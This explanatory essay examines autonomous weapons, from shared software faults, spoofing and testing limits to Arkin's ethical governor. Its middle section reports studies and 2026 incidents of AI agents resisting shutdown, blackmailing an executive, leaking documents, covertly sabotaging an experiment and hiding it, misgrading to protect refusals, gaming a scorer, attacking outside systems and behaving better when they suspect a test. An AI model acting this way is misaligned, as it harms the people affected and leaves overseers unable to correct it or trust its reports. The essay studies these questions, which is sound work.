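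Grounding the fleet also shows an advantage of identical machines. Once the authorities accepted that the design was unsafe, they could stop every copy and then fix them all with the same repair, whereas an army has no comparable way to correct fear in all its soldiers.

Spare equipment gives little protection against a shared weakness. Scharre notes that one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 because they stood on low ground. Similarly, buying more checkpoint guns that run the same program wouldn't protect against a flaw in that program.

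Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That is plausible for errors of perception, where one tired soldier mistakes a waving arm for a weapon and the next one doesn't. It is less convincing when an army has trained everyone alike, as it did the Patriot crews, or when a custom such as blooding has spread through a regiment.

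### When fast systems meet

Several machines can do harm together even if each is working as its owner intended. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to Scharre, American regulators traced this "flash crash" to a single automated sale. Nobody had set the selling program to take account of price or time, so it completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than any person can react, responded to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

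People were supervising the market, but they could not react at that speed. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Regulators published their explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later, and other researchers have disputed it. Scharre thinks that several causes combined and that automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators have since pursued "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price drops too quickly, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015.

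Testing each program alone would probably not have revealed the danger, and nobody could have tested them all together because competitors do not share their programs. Two opposing armies with automatic guns would have the same problem. One gun might fire at a stray dog, the other might classify the shot as an attack, and both sides could be exchanging fire before an officer had time to intervene. Scharre calls the worst case a "flash war" in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, and he adds in his longer study that war has no referee to call a halt. The flash crash is only indirect evidence for this, because stock markets connect thousands of programs through one set of prices and few battlefields are as tightly linked.

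### An enemy's purpose in a machine that has none

In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using his own trading programs to manipulate the market. A senior regulator said his conduct was significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the flash crash. If that is right, a person's deliberate actions contributed to what looked like an accident.

Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for exploiting a machine's predictable responses, which doesn't require tampering with its software. A bomber who watches the checkpoint for a week can learn to drive at 55 kilometres an hour. Somebody who wants to kill civilians could move the warning sign closer to the gun, so that drivers brake too late and the gun shoots them, even though the gun itself has no wish to kill anyone.

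An attacker can also feed a machine false data, which is known as spoofing. In 2015 experiments that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed image-recognition programs pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The programs identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A commander can usually guess what might fool a human guard, but would have trouble predicting these errors because they were so unlike human ones.

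The remaining option is to take over the machine itself. In 2015, two hackers showed that they could remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Scharre argued in Defense One that autonomy makes a captured weapon easier to use. A thief needs a working copy of the pilot's controls to fly a stolen remote-controlled drone, but only has to give an autonomous drone new orders. An enemy who breaks into the gun's software might also gain control of all two hundred checkpoints, whereas a smuggler who bribes a guard compromises only that guard.

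### How much damage before someone can stop it

Scharre, who helped to set Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, assumes that some failures will happen however careful the engineers are. He takes this from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that nobody can foresee, and if each fault quickly leads to the next, nobody has time to intervene. So he asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person was able to correct it, and calls this its damage potential. A rough version is:

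damage = harm per wrongful attack × attacks per hour × hours until someone stops it

The weapon's ammunition and range set an upper limit on the damage. Suppose a faulty checkpoint gun fires on one harmless car an hour. If a soldier has to approve each shot and realises after the first that something is wrong, the gun hits one car. If the soldier only supervises and takes three hours to work out the problem, it hits about three. If nobody looks until morning, it may hit a dozen. Scharre would then add up the damage from every gun with the same fault.

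He compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has chosen, so a faulty sensor has little chance to find the wrong target. The Harpy, which searches a wide area and dives into any radar it finds, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. It has far longer to go wrong, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval could keep attacking the wrong targets until its missiles ran out.

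A person who is present may still be slow to correct a problem, because they have to understand it first. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators were in the control room from the start but took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Its indicator light had also failed.

The Patriot shootings give Scharre's account some support. Operators halted the system once its mistakes became apparent, though they did not save either aircraft. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more, since whatever made it misidentify the Tornado was likely to recur. He reports that a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 a day later, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

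Scharre compares weapons that need approval for each attack with weapons that don't, so his comparison doesn't show whether either is safer than a soldier with a rifle. It also measures only the harm a weapon does by firing, not the harm that delay can cause. He recognises the harm from delay elsewhere in the study, where he counts at least 30 countries with automatic defences, such as naval close-in guns, that can fire without waiting for approval.

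### What testing can find

Testing is good at finding faults that testers can imagine and reproduce. They can drive cars with roof racks past the gun in the rain, or disconnect a sensor to see what happens. Tests had revealed weaknesses behind two of these disasters, but the organisations put the machines into service anyway. The Patriot's coded identification signal had performed very poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Boeing's own test pilot had been through an MCAS scenario in which 10 seconds made the difference between a recoverable fault and a catastrophic one.

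Rare faults are much harder to find. If a gun makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. (At an error rate of 3/n, the chance of n clean trials is about 5%.) They would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the gun makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000. Even that error rate might be too high. Scharre points out that it could still lead to hundreds of mistakes in a campaign with millions of encounters.

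Large programs also have too many possible states to test them all. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though many might never matter.

The usual test of a learned system can also miss faults that appear only in new conditions. As Colijn and Podar explain, developers split a collection of examples at random, train the program on one part and test it on the other. This shows whether the program has just memorised its examples, and how often it errs on similar ones. But if every example comes from the same road in the same few months, the test doesn't show how the program will perform on a different road or later in the war. The gun that learned to fire at lone drivers would pass, because all the attackers in the test recordings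 would be driving alone too.

Retesting with new recordings can catch some of these faults, but someone has to establish which cars in the recordings were hostile, and that may be impossible after the gun has destroyed them. An enemy also has a strong incentive to look for conditions the testers left out.

Colijn and Podar conclude that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons, but their argument does not support a claim that broad. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea encounters a much narrower range of situations than one beside a public road, so testers can cover a larger share of them. Colijn and Podar also describe systems that behave well under supervision and differently once in use, a fault that testing would be least reliable at detecting. Their example is a surveillance system that reports false enemy positions to avoid being shut down. This example comes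 close to giving the machine an aim of its own.

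## Whether AI systems now have aims of their own

The surveillance system that files false reports to stay switched on is imaginary, but researchers have seen real AI programs do comparable things in tests. Most of the argument over autonomous weapons assumes that machines have no aims of their own. That assumption is safe for a gun that fires at anything moving above a set speed, but it is harder to defend for agents built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can make plans, write emails and operate other software.

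When researchers say these agents have goals, they mean that the programs adjust their behaviour as circumstances change, in ways that bring about a particular result. Having a goal in this sense need not involve any feeling, and the goal may still be the principal's rather than the agent's own.

### Where a machine's goals come from

Many of the goals that machines pursue belong to the people who build or command them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a fictional company founder asked an AI agent to tidy his records, which showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs. The aim of hiding the money was the founder's, and the agent acted as an AI henchman, loyal enough to its principal to break the law for him.

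A machine can also adopt subgoals that nobody assigned but that help it finish its task. A robot sent for coffee will try to open a door in its way, but it will stop trying if the errand is cancelled.

Training can give a model goals that persist across tasks. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers tried to produce such a goal by training models on short answers that treated the models' own continued operation as worth preserving. They then tested the models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued openly for its survival, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. This shows that training can instil such a trait, but not that ordinary training does so by accident.

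Only a lasting goal of this kind would be much like the soldier's wish to get home alive. But a subgoal can be just as dangerous during the task, and staying switched on is a useful subgoal for almost any task.

### Why a coffee robot would guard its off switch

Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care. A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. In a conference talk on the idea, he said that chess machines, like military robots, could do harm (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

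The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If somebody might switch it off on the way, and it can press a button that disables that person, its best plan includes pressing the button. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell's point that this requires "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct".

A short condition shows how the reasoning works. Let G be how much better the goal turns out if the machine keeps running, d how far it can reduce the chance of shutdown by interfering, and c what interfering costs it. A machine that calculates in this way interferes when

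d × G > c

Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off. Disabling the switch removes that chance and so raises the robot's expected score by 0.02. The robot will therefore disable the switch if doing so doesn't lower its score in some other way, but not if it requires a detour that lowers the score by 0.05.

*No coffee if dead* points out that the argument that a robot will resist shutdown applies only to an agent that can predict how its own shutdown would affect its task, and only if nobody has taken measures to prevent such resistance. The checkpoint gun has no representation of its own future, so it will never try to prevent its own shutdown.

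In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone pressing it. If it prefers what would follow a shutdown, it will press the button itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) infers from Thornley's work that patience, which makes an agent more useful, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere. In the condition above, a patient agent has a larger G because it gives more weight to what it could still do later.

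Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. People often care about both. The guard who turned down a bribe did so partly because he would have felt like a crook, and training an agent to be reluctant to resist shutdown would similarly raise c. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep working but also prefer to stop if someone asks. It may also have several goals, including respect for what people want, and survival might serve one goal at the expense of another.

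Other researchers have tried to show mathematically that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. That seems right, since developers don't pick goals at random. The coffee argument explains why a capable machine could resist shutdown without fearing death, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given machine will.

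Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared, so much of it may have come from an unclear task.

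### Anthropic's simulated company

The best-known tests are in *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025 by the American AI company Anthropic. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional firm, each acting as an agent called Alex that could read all the firm's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the primary goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the firm was moving towards a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system sharing that outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair, though nobody told Alex to use this information.

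Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers then separated the two pressures. In one variation they gave Alex no goal and described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. In another, they kept the conflict over American interests but guaranteed Alex's position, and a supposed rival company asked it for confidential documents. These are the results for six of the models:

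| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking documents: conflicting goal only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

GPT-4.1's behavior fits the coffee argument. It blackmailed Kyle when its survival served an assigned goal, and did not when it had no such goal. It also leaked documents when its survival was not at stake. Opus 4 is harder to explain this way. Its successor would have done the same job better, yet removing the goal lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate by only ten percentage points.

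Opus 4 may still have had no settled wish to survive. Some models' written reasoning included doubts that the new system had the same priorities. Other models' reasoning included the assumption that replacing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run in the document test produced a leak.

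Opus 4 also took up whatever goal the researchers gave it. They tried eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and each led to some leaking. The rate was lowest, at 2% of runs, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, and highest, at 84%, when the goal was individual autonomy. An agent with strong political aims of its own would presumably not leak secrets for both sides of the same question.

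The choice was deliberately artificial. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that any successor would agree with Kyle. The researchers had revised the scenario repeatedly to make Anthropic's models misbehave. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of messages, which may have suggested to the model that the affair was there to be used. The 96% rate therefore measures how often Opus 4 chose blackmail over failure in one contrived story, not how likely an office assistant is to blackmail its manager. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use.

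In another version, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. This may mean tests underestimate the danger. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so the figures don't establish what it believed.

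### How later models behaved

heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic blamed the original behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's evidence. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary conversations without software tools. The researchers think this training gave a model little guidance when it was put in charge of a company's email, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of AIs behaving well cut the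 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Training on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also discussed the ethics reduced it to about 3%. Good results on one test could also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

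In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. In one simulation, a team at a research laboratory had overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment on another model's capacity for introspection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Many of those ten intervened openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. Gemini remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test, so it may have interfered partly because the scenario obviously invited it to.

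A simpler experiment by the same team comes closer to showing a lasting goal. They asked models to grade transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and the correct grade was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the models that developers would use transcripts with that grade to train future models out of such refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong grade 74.4% of the time. When told instead that a "compliant" grade would discourage such refusals, it gave the wrong grade 3.3% of the time. When allowed to decline to grade, the model usually did, but it still gave the wrong grade in 16.7% of cases in the first version.

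Nobody had told the model to protect refusals, and neither its own survival nor an assigned task required it to. The most plausible explanation is a preference left by training. The researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as surveillance, so the lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models lack preferences of this kind. The values presumably came from Anthropic's training, although Anthropic's published principles forbid acting on them in this way. Their origin in training doesn't show that they aren't the model's own, since a soldier's conscience also comes from other people and is still considered his.

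### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that some 700 had joined the attack.

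In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly expected the scorer to fail them for obvious cheating. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This resembles reward hacking, except that the agents were also investigating how the score was produced.

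Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. This counts against a simple wish to survive, but less than the same sacrifice by soldiers would. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal OpenAI model, and a copy that stops may lose only what the other copies still have. The copies also did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

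The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused almost entirely on a single week. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards. The investigators could report what the agents wrote about their reasons, but not which part of training had made the agents so persistent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own later that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some involved deception that nobody had asked for. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because people outside the institute were suspicious.

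AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other runs went wrong even though the agent had all the instructions it needed. No agent tried to break out of its test environment. AISI couldn't tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

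### Role-play, badly set goals or self-interest

Kutasov and colleagues offer a form of the role-play reading, in which the model continues a familiar story about a threatened machine. This explains why the character's name and stories about well-behaved AIs had such a large effect. Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the reading, because a character in a story also treats the story's events as real. Role-play explains the grading experiment less well, because that experiment had little drama and the errors varied with the consequences of the grade.

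Another reading is that people set the goal badly and the agent pursued it too literally. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, applies a version of this to the blackmail tests, arguing that the testers assigned the goal and Claude treated survival as a means to a mission it saw as ethically important. He also sees early moral reasoning in Claude's disobedience. The assigned mission fits GPT-4.1's results, but it can't explain Opus 4's 86% without one, and leaking secrets for either of two opposite causes is poor evidence of ethical judgement.

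Salib (2025), a law professor, comes closer to reading the models' behaviour as self-interested in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. He makes no claim about their "true" intentions or experience, but argues that their acts were purposeful in a behaviourist sense, because misconduct was common under threat and almost absent without one. This is good evidence that the threat affected the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that they valued their survival, because a threat could equally prompt a model to play a role or obstruct the task it was given.

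Better evidence would come from situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. If a badly set goal is responsible, clearer instructions should remove the behaviour, as they did in DeepMind's version of the shutdown test. If role-play is responsible, the behaviour should depend on names and dramatic details, and fade when the same choice is presented without them, such as in a spreadsheet. If something like self-interest is responsible, the behaviour should persist after both changes. The most informative test would put an agent's survival in conflict with its task, for instance by giving it a job that it could finish only by shutting itself down permanently.

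In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. An impartial judge would give the same answer both times. Most models let their position override the merits in more than 40% of cases, typically by inventing drawbacks to switching when they were the system in use and dismissing those drawbacks when they were the successor. The bias shrank when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same model. The results fit self-interest, but they also fit a model imitating the many people in its training text who defend their own jobs.

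Behaviour alone may not show whether an AI system has aims of its own, so training records matter too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If training rewarded the agents for getting round obstacles, there would be less need to suppose they valued anything beyond the score.

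### What difference it makes to a victim

A blackmail email from an AI model puts an executive's marriage and job at risk whether the model has aims of its own or is only playing a part. If an army ever put such a model in charge of a gun at a checkpoint, a family stopped there would also be in danger either way.

Someone who could be blackmailed next has more reason to care which explanation is right, because each calls for a different remedy. If the goal was badly set, the company can rewrite the model's instructions, though in Anthropic's tests telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage only reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. If the model was role-playing, the developer needs to train it differently. If the model has something like an interest in continuing, news of its replacement is itself dangerous, and the company should keep shutdown plans out of company email, much as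 an employer might cut off a worker's access before dismissing him.

Whatever the cause, a model that behaves better when it treats a situation as a test poses the same problem as a guard who behaves well only when watched. Until developers can rule out this behavior in a model, a clean test record is weaker evidence about that model than about a gun with a speed threshold.

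## The argument that machines would behave better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin built his case for armed robots around machines much simpler than a language model, whose designers would leave out fear, anger and the wish to survive. Arkin doesn't expect them to be perfectly ethical, only to behave better than human soldiers do. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers commit many of their crimes out of fear, anger or the wish to stay alive.
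2. Designers can build a robot that has none of these, and an army can let it hold fire at the risk of losing it.
3. Better sensors and faster processing will eventually let robots recognise targets at least as well as soldiers do.
4. So robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers.

The conclusion also assumes that armies would choose to use robots in this way.

### Fear, anger and orders

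Arkin cites a sociological study of the Vietnam War, as well as the survey of troops in Iraq, as evidence that emotion leads to crime. The Vietnam study found that 8% of men in light combat, a third of those in moderate combat and all of those in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or helped in the murder of noncombatants. Because the study counts witnesses together with participants, it can't show how many men committed crimes.

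Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes revenge for dead comrades, frustration and youth, none of which would affect a robot. It also includes unclear orders, frequent changes of commander and pressure to produce a high body count, all of which come from the army. An army that wants a high body count can make that a robot's goal, and the robot may pursue it more consistently than soldiers would.

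The argument is strongest for shootings like those at the Afghan checkpoints, where soldiers feared for their lives. That fear can lower a soldier's threshold for firing, C/(C + L), to about 9%. An autonomous gun has no life to lose, so if the army minds shooting a harmless family a hundred times as much as losing the gun, the threshold rises to 99%. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin says that robots can "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find difficult.

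This argument works only if nobody is standing near the gun. Suppose ten people are queuing beside it and the approaching car holds two. If the army counts every life equally, it should fire once the chance of a bomb exceeds 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%, whether a soldier or a program controls the gun. To benefit much from an expendable gun, the army would have to place it far in front of everyone else.

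Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this may be one reason an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also suggests that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter them, though an unarmed robot with a camera and a transmitter could do the same.

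### The ethical governor

To keep a robot within the law, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", which he named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is a program that sits between the robot's controls and its weapons and can block any attack. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such programs, notes that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor allows an attack only if four conditions hold:

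- λ ≥ τ, where λ is the robot's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and τ is a threshold that the army sets before the mission
- the attack breaks no prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals
- at least one rule of engagement requires an attack
- D ≤ Dmax, where D is the expected harm to civilians and buildings, and Dmax is the most harm the army will accept for a target of that importance

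Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the program from one mission to the next, and two people must approve any change to them. Commanders load the rules of engagement separately for each mission. The program searches the available weapons and aiming points for the combination that does the least harm.

Arkin's group tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found an aiming point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the expected harm was within the limit for a target of that military importance. The researchers had made up these limits for the test, and officers would have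 to set them in a real war.

Suppose the army sets τ at 95% for the checkpoint, forbids firing towards a clinic across the road, and requires the gun to stop vehicles that attack the post. A car approaches at dusk, and the program estimates a 70% chance that it is an attacker. The governor blocks the shot, which leaves time to use a searchlight or get a better view. The governor repeats the whole check each time the controls propose an attack, so the gun can still hold fire if the driver brakes at the last moment.

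An officer's order to shoot at every car after dark would also fail the check, because darkness doesn't identify a target. The officer could still override the governor. According to Communications of the ACM, the operator would see why the robot was holding fire, and two people would then have to approve the shot. Military lawyers would receive a message for later review, and Arkin hopes this would discourage illegal attacks. The patrols that Brereton investigated might have found it easy to get a second person's approval, but they would have had more trouble getting around a message they couldn't edit.

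Now suppose the program mistakes a roof rack for a gun barrel and puts its certainty at 97%. The clinic is not in the line of fire, the rules require the gun to stop attackers, and the program counts nobody in the car as a civilian. The shot meets every condition, so the gun fires and kills the family. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* objects that the governor helps only if the robot has already classified the situation correctly. Arkin himself lists better recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

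He cautioned in IEEE Spectrum that ethical robots were not a short-term goal for current conflicts, which were typically counterinsurgencies, and would take considerable time to achieve even for wars between states. The Afghan checkpoints were part of a counterinsurgency, so although they illustrate the human failings he wants to remove, he didn't think robots were ready to replace soldiers in that kind of war.

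### Impartial enforcers, mercenaries and dogs

In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014) argues that the ideals behind the rule of law call for automating its enforcement as far as possible. The law is supposed to bind everybody by the same principles, but in his view the people who enforce it are partial, weak-willed and easily exhausted, whereas robots could be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". He points out that armies already divide up moral work, so a robot doing a private's job wouldn't have to master the whole law of war any more than a private does.

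MacIntosh also disputes that a person should always reconsider an attack just before it kills. An officer's careful decision in advance may be better than the one she would make in the confusion of battle, when horror or pity may tempt her to stop. New facts, such as many more people at the target than she expected, are still a good reason to reconsider. At the checkpoint, this reasoning favours a high threshold that the army set calmly over a frightened soldier's decision three seconds before impact. But it could also favour the army's threshold over the judgement of a soldier who can see a child at the window, even though the gun can't take the child into account unless somebody has programmed it to recognise one.

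A gun can't be bribed and has no old quarrels to settle, but it can apply an unfair rule impartially. A speed threshold of 60 kilometres an hour falls hardest on people who can't afford new brakes, even though it applies equally to every car. Some legal terms, such as "excessive" harm to civilians, also require judgement, and a program can apply them consistently only after someone has decided what they mean. MacIntosh recognises that how far law can be automated depends partly on whether laws are unambiguous rules. He also thinks that perceiving what is in front of the robot is harder to automate than applying rules, and perception is also the weakness of Arkin's governor.

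Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, compares autonomous weapons with agents that armies already use, such as mercenaries and military working dogs. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) concludes that some of the most common objections to the weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances. His later book, *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, uses the same comparison to examine trust, control, accountability and motivation.

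States have long fought with agents whose motives they couldn't rely on. A mercenary fights for pay and may leave for a better offer, and a dog knows nothing about the laws of war. An army can still use them if it has good evidence of how they behave, from the mercenary's record or the dog's training. If such evidence is enough to justify using a dog, a machine that behaves at least as reliably may be no worse.

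The comparison is a good reply to anyone who objects only that a machine lacks a soldier's motives. It is less helpful about scale, because two hundred guns can share one fault, whereas a dog bites one person at a time and has a handler close enough to call it off. It also won't persuade people who think states shouldn't hire mercenaries. Baker told UNSW that autonomous weapons would probably play little more than a supplementary role for some time, because sophisticated ones would be expensive and simple ones would have limited abilities.

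### Telling fighters from civilians

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) follows the debate between Arkin and his critics through two rounds, and sides with the critics in the first. A robot would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, often while moving and in poor light. Even if it recognised every rifle, it couldn't assume that everyone carrying one was a fighter, since in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour. It would also have to recognise unarmed people to count the civilians an attack might kill. Some combatants aren't lawful targets either, and a robot may be unable to tell a badly wounded soldier lying alone from one lying in ambush.

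The law also forbids disproportionate attacks, in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sparrow points out that this advantage depends on what else the army could do, whether the opportunity will come again and how the enemy is likely to respond. He finds it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) likewise concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack was proportionate. Arkin's prototype avoided much of the problem because people specified how important each target was.

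Large language models can now discuss at length whether an attack would be proportionate, but that doesn't show that their judgements would be reliable in a battle, with seconds to decide and false reports coming in.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics exaggerate how much the law requires soldiers to work out what people intend. A uniformed enemy is generally a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Soldiers surrender through recognised acts, such as laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and civilians lose their protection through acts such as firing at troops or delivering ammunition to the front line. Heller thinks a machine could learn to recognise most of these acts. He concedes that it would struggle to assess military advantage, but sees no reason to believe that soldiers do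 better. But a lack of evidence that soldiers judge military advantage well doesn't show that a machine would match them.

His point about visible acts helps little at the checkpoint, where attackers wear no uniform and drive ordinary cars. The only act that clearly identifies a suicide bomber is setting off the bomb, and by then it is too late to shoot.

Some designers would have the gun alert a person whenever its confidence was low. Sparrow objects that this would give up the machine's speed and require a radio link. He adds that if a machine can't answer an ethical question reliably, it can't detect when its answers are unreliable either. This seems too strong, because a program can detect that fog has blocked its camera without identifying what is behind the fog. But programs can also give wrong answers with high confidence, as some image classifiers did when they labeled static as animals,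 and in those cases the gun wouldn't alert anyone.

### Easier targets and the case for regulation

Arkin's argument is stronger when the targets are submarines, aircraft, artillery and air defences. Sparrow accepts that these are much easier to recognise, because they have few civilian counterparts nearby. He allows that autonomous weapons might even be more reliable than people in a limited area. Surrender and incapacity would still be hard to recognise. A warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

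In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) uses differences like these to argue against banning autonomous weapons. The law already prohibits attacks that fail to distinguish combatants from civilians or cause disproportionate harm, whatever weapon an army uses. Whether a particular robot can comply is an empirical question, so he sees no reason to ban all of them in advance. He would instead require the robots to meet special technical standards of reliability, and their makers and users to follow legal standards that allow courts to assign responsibility.

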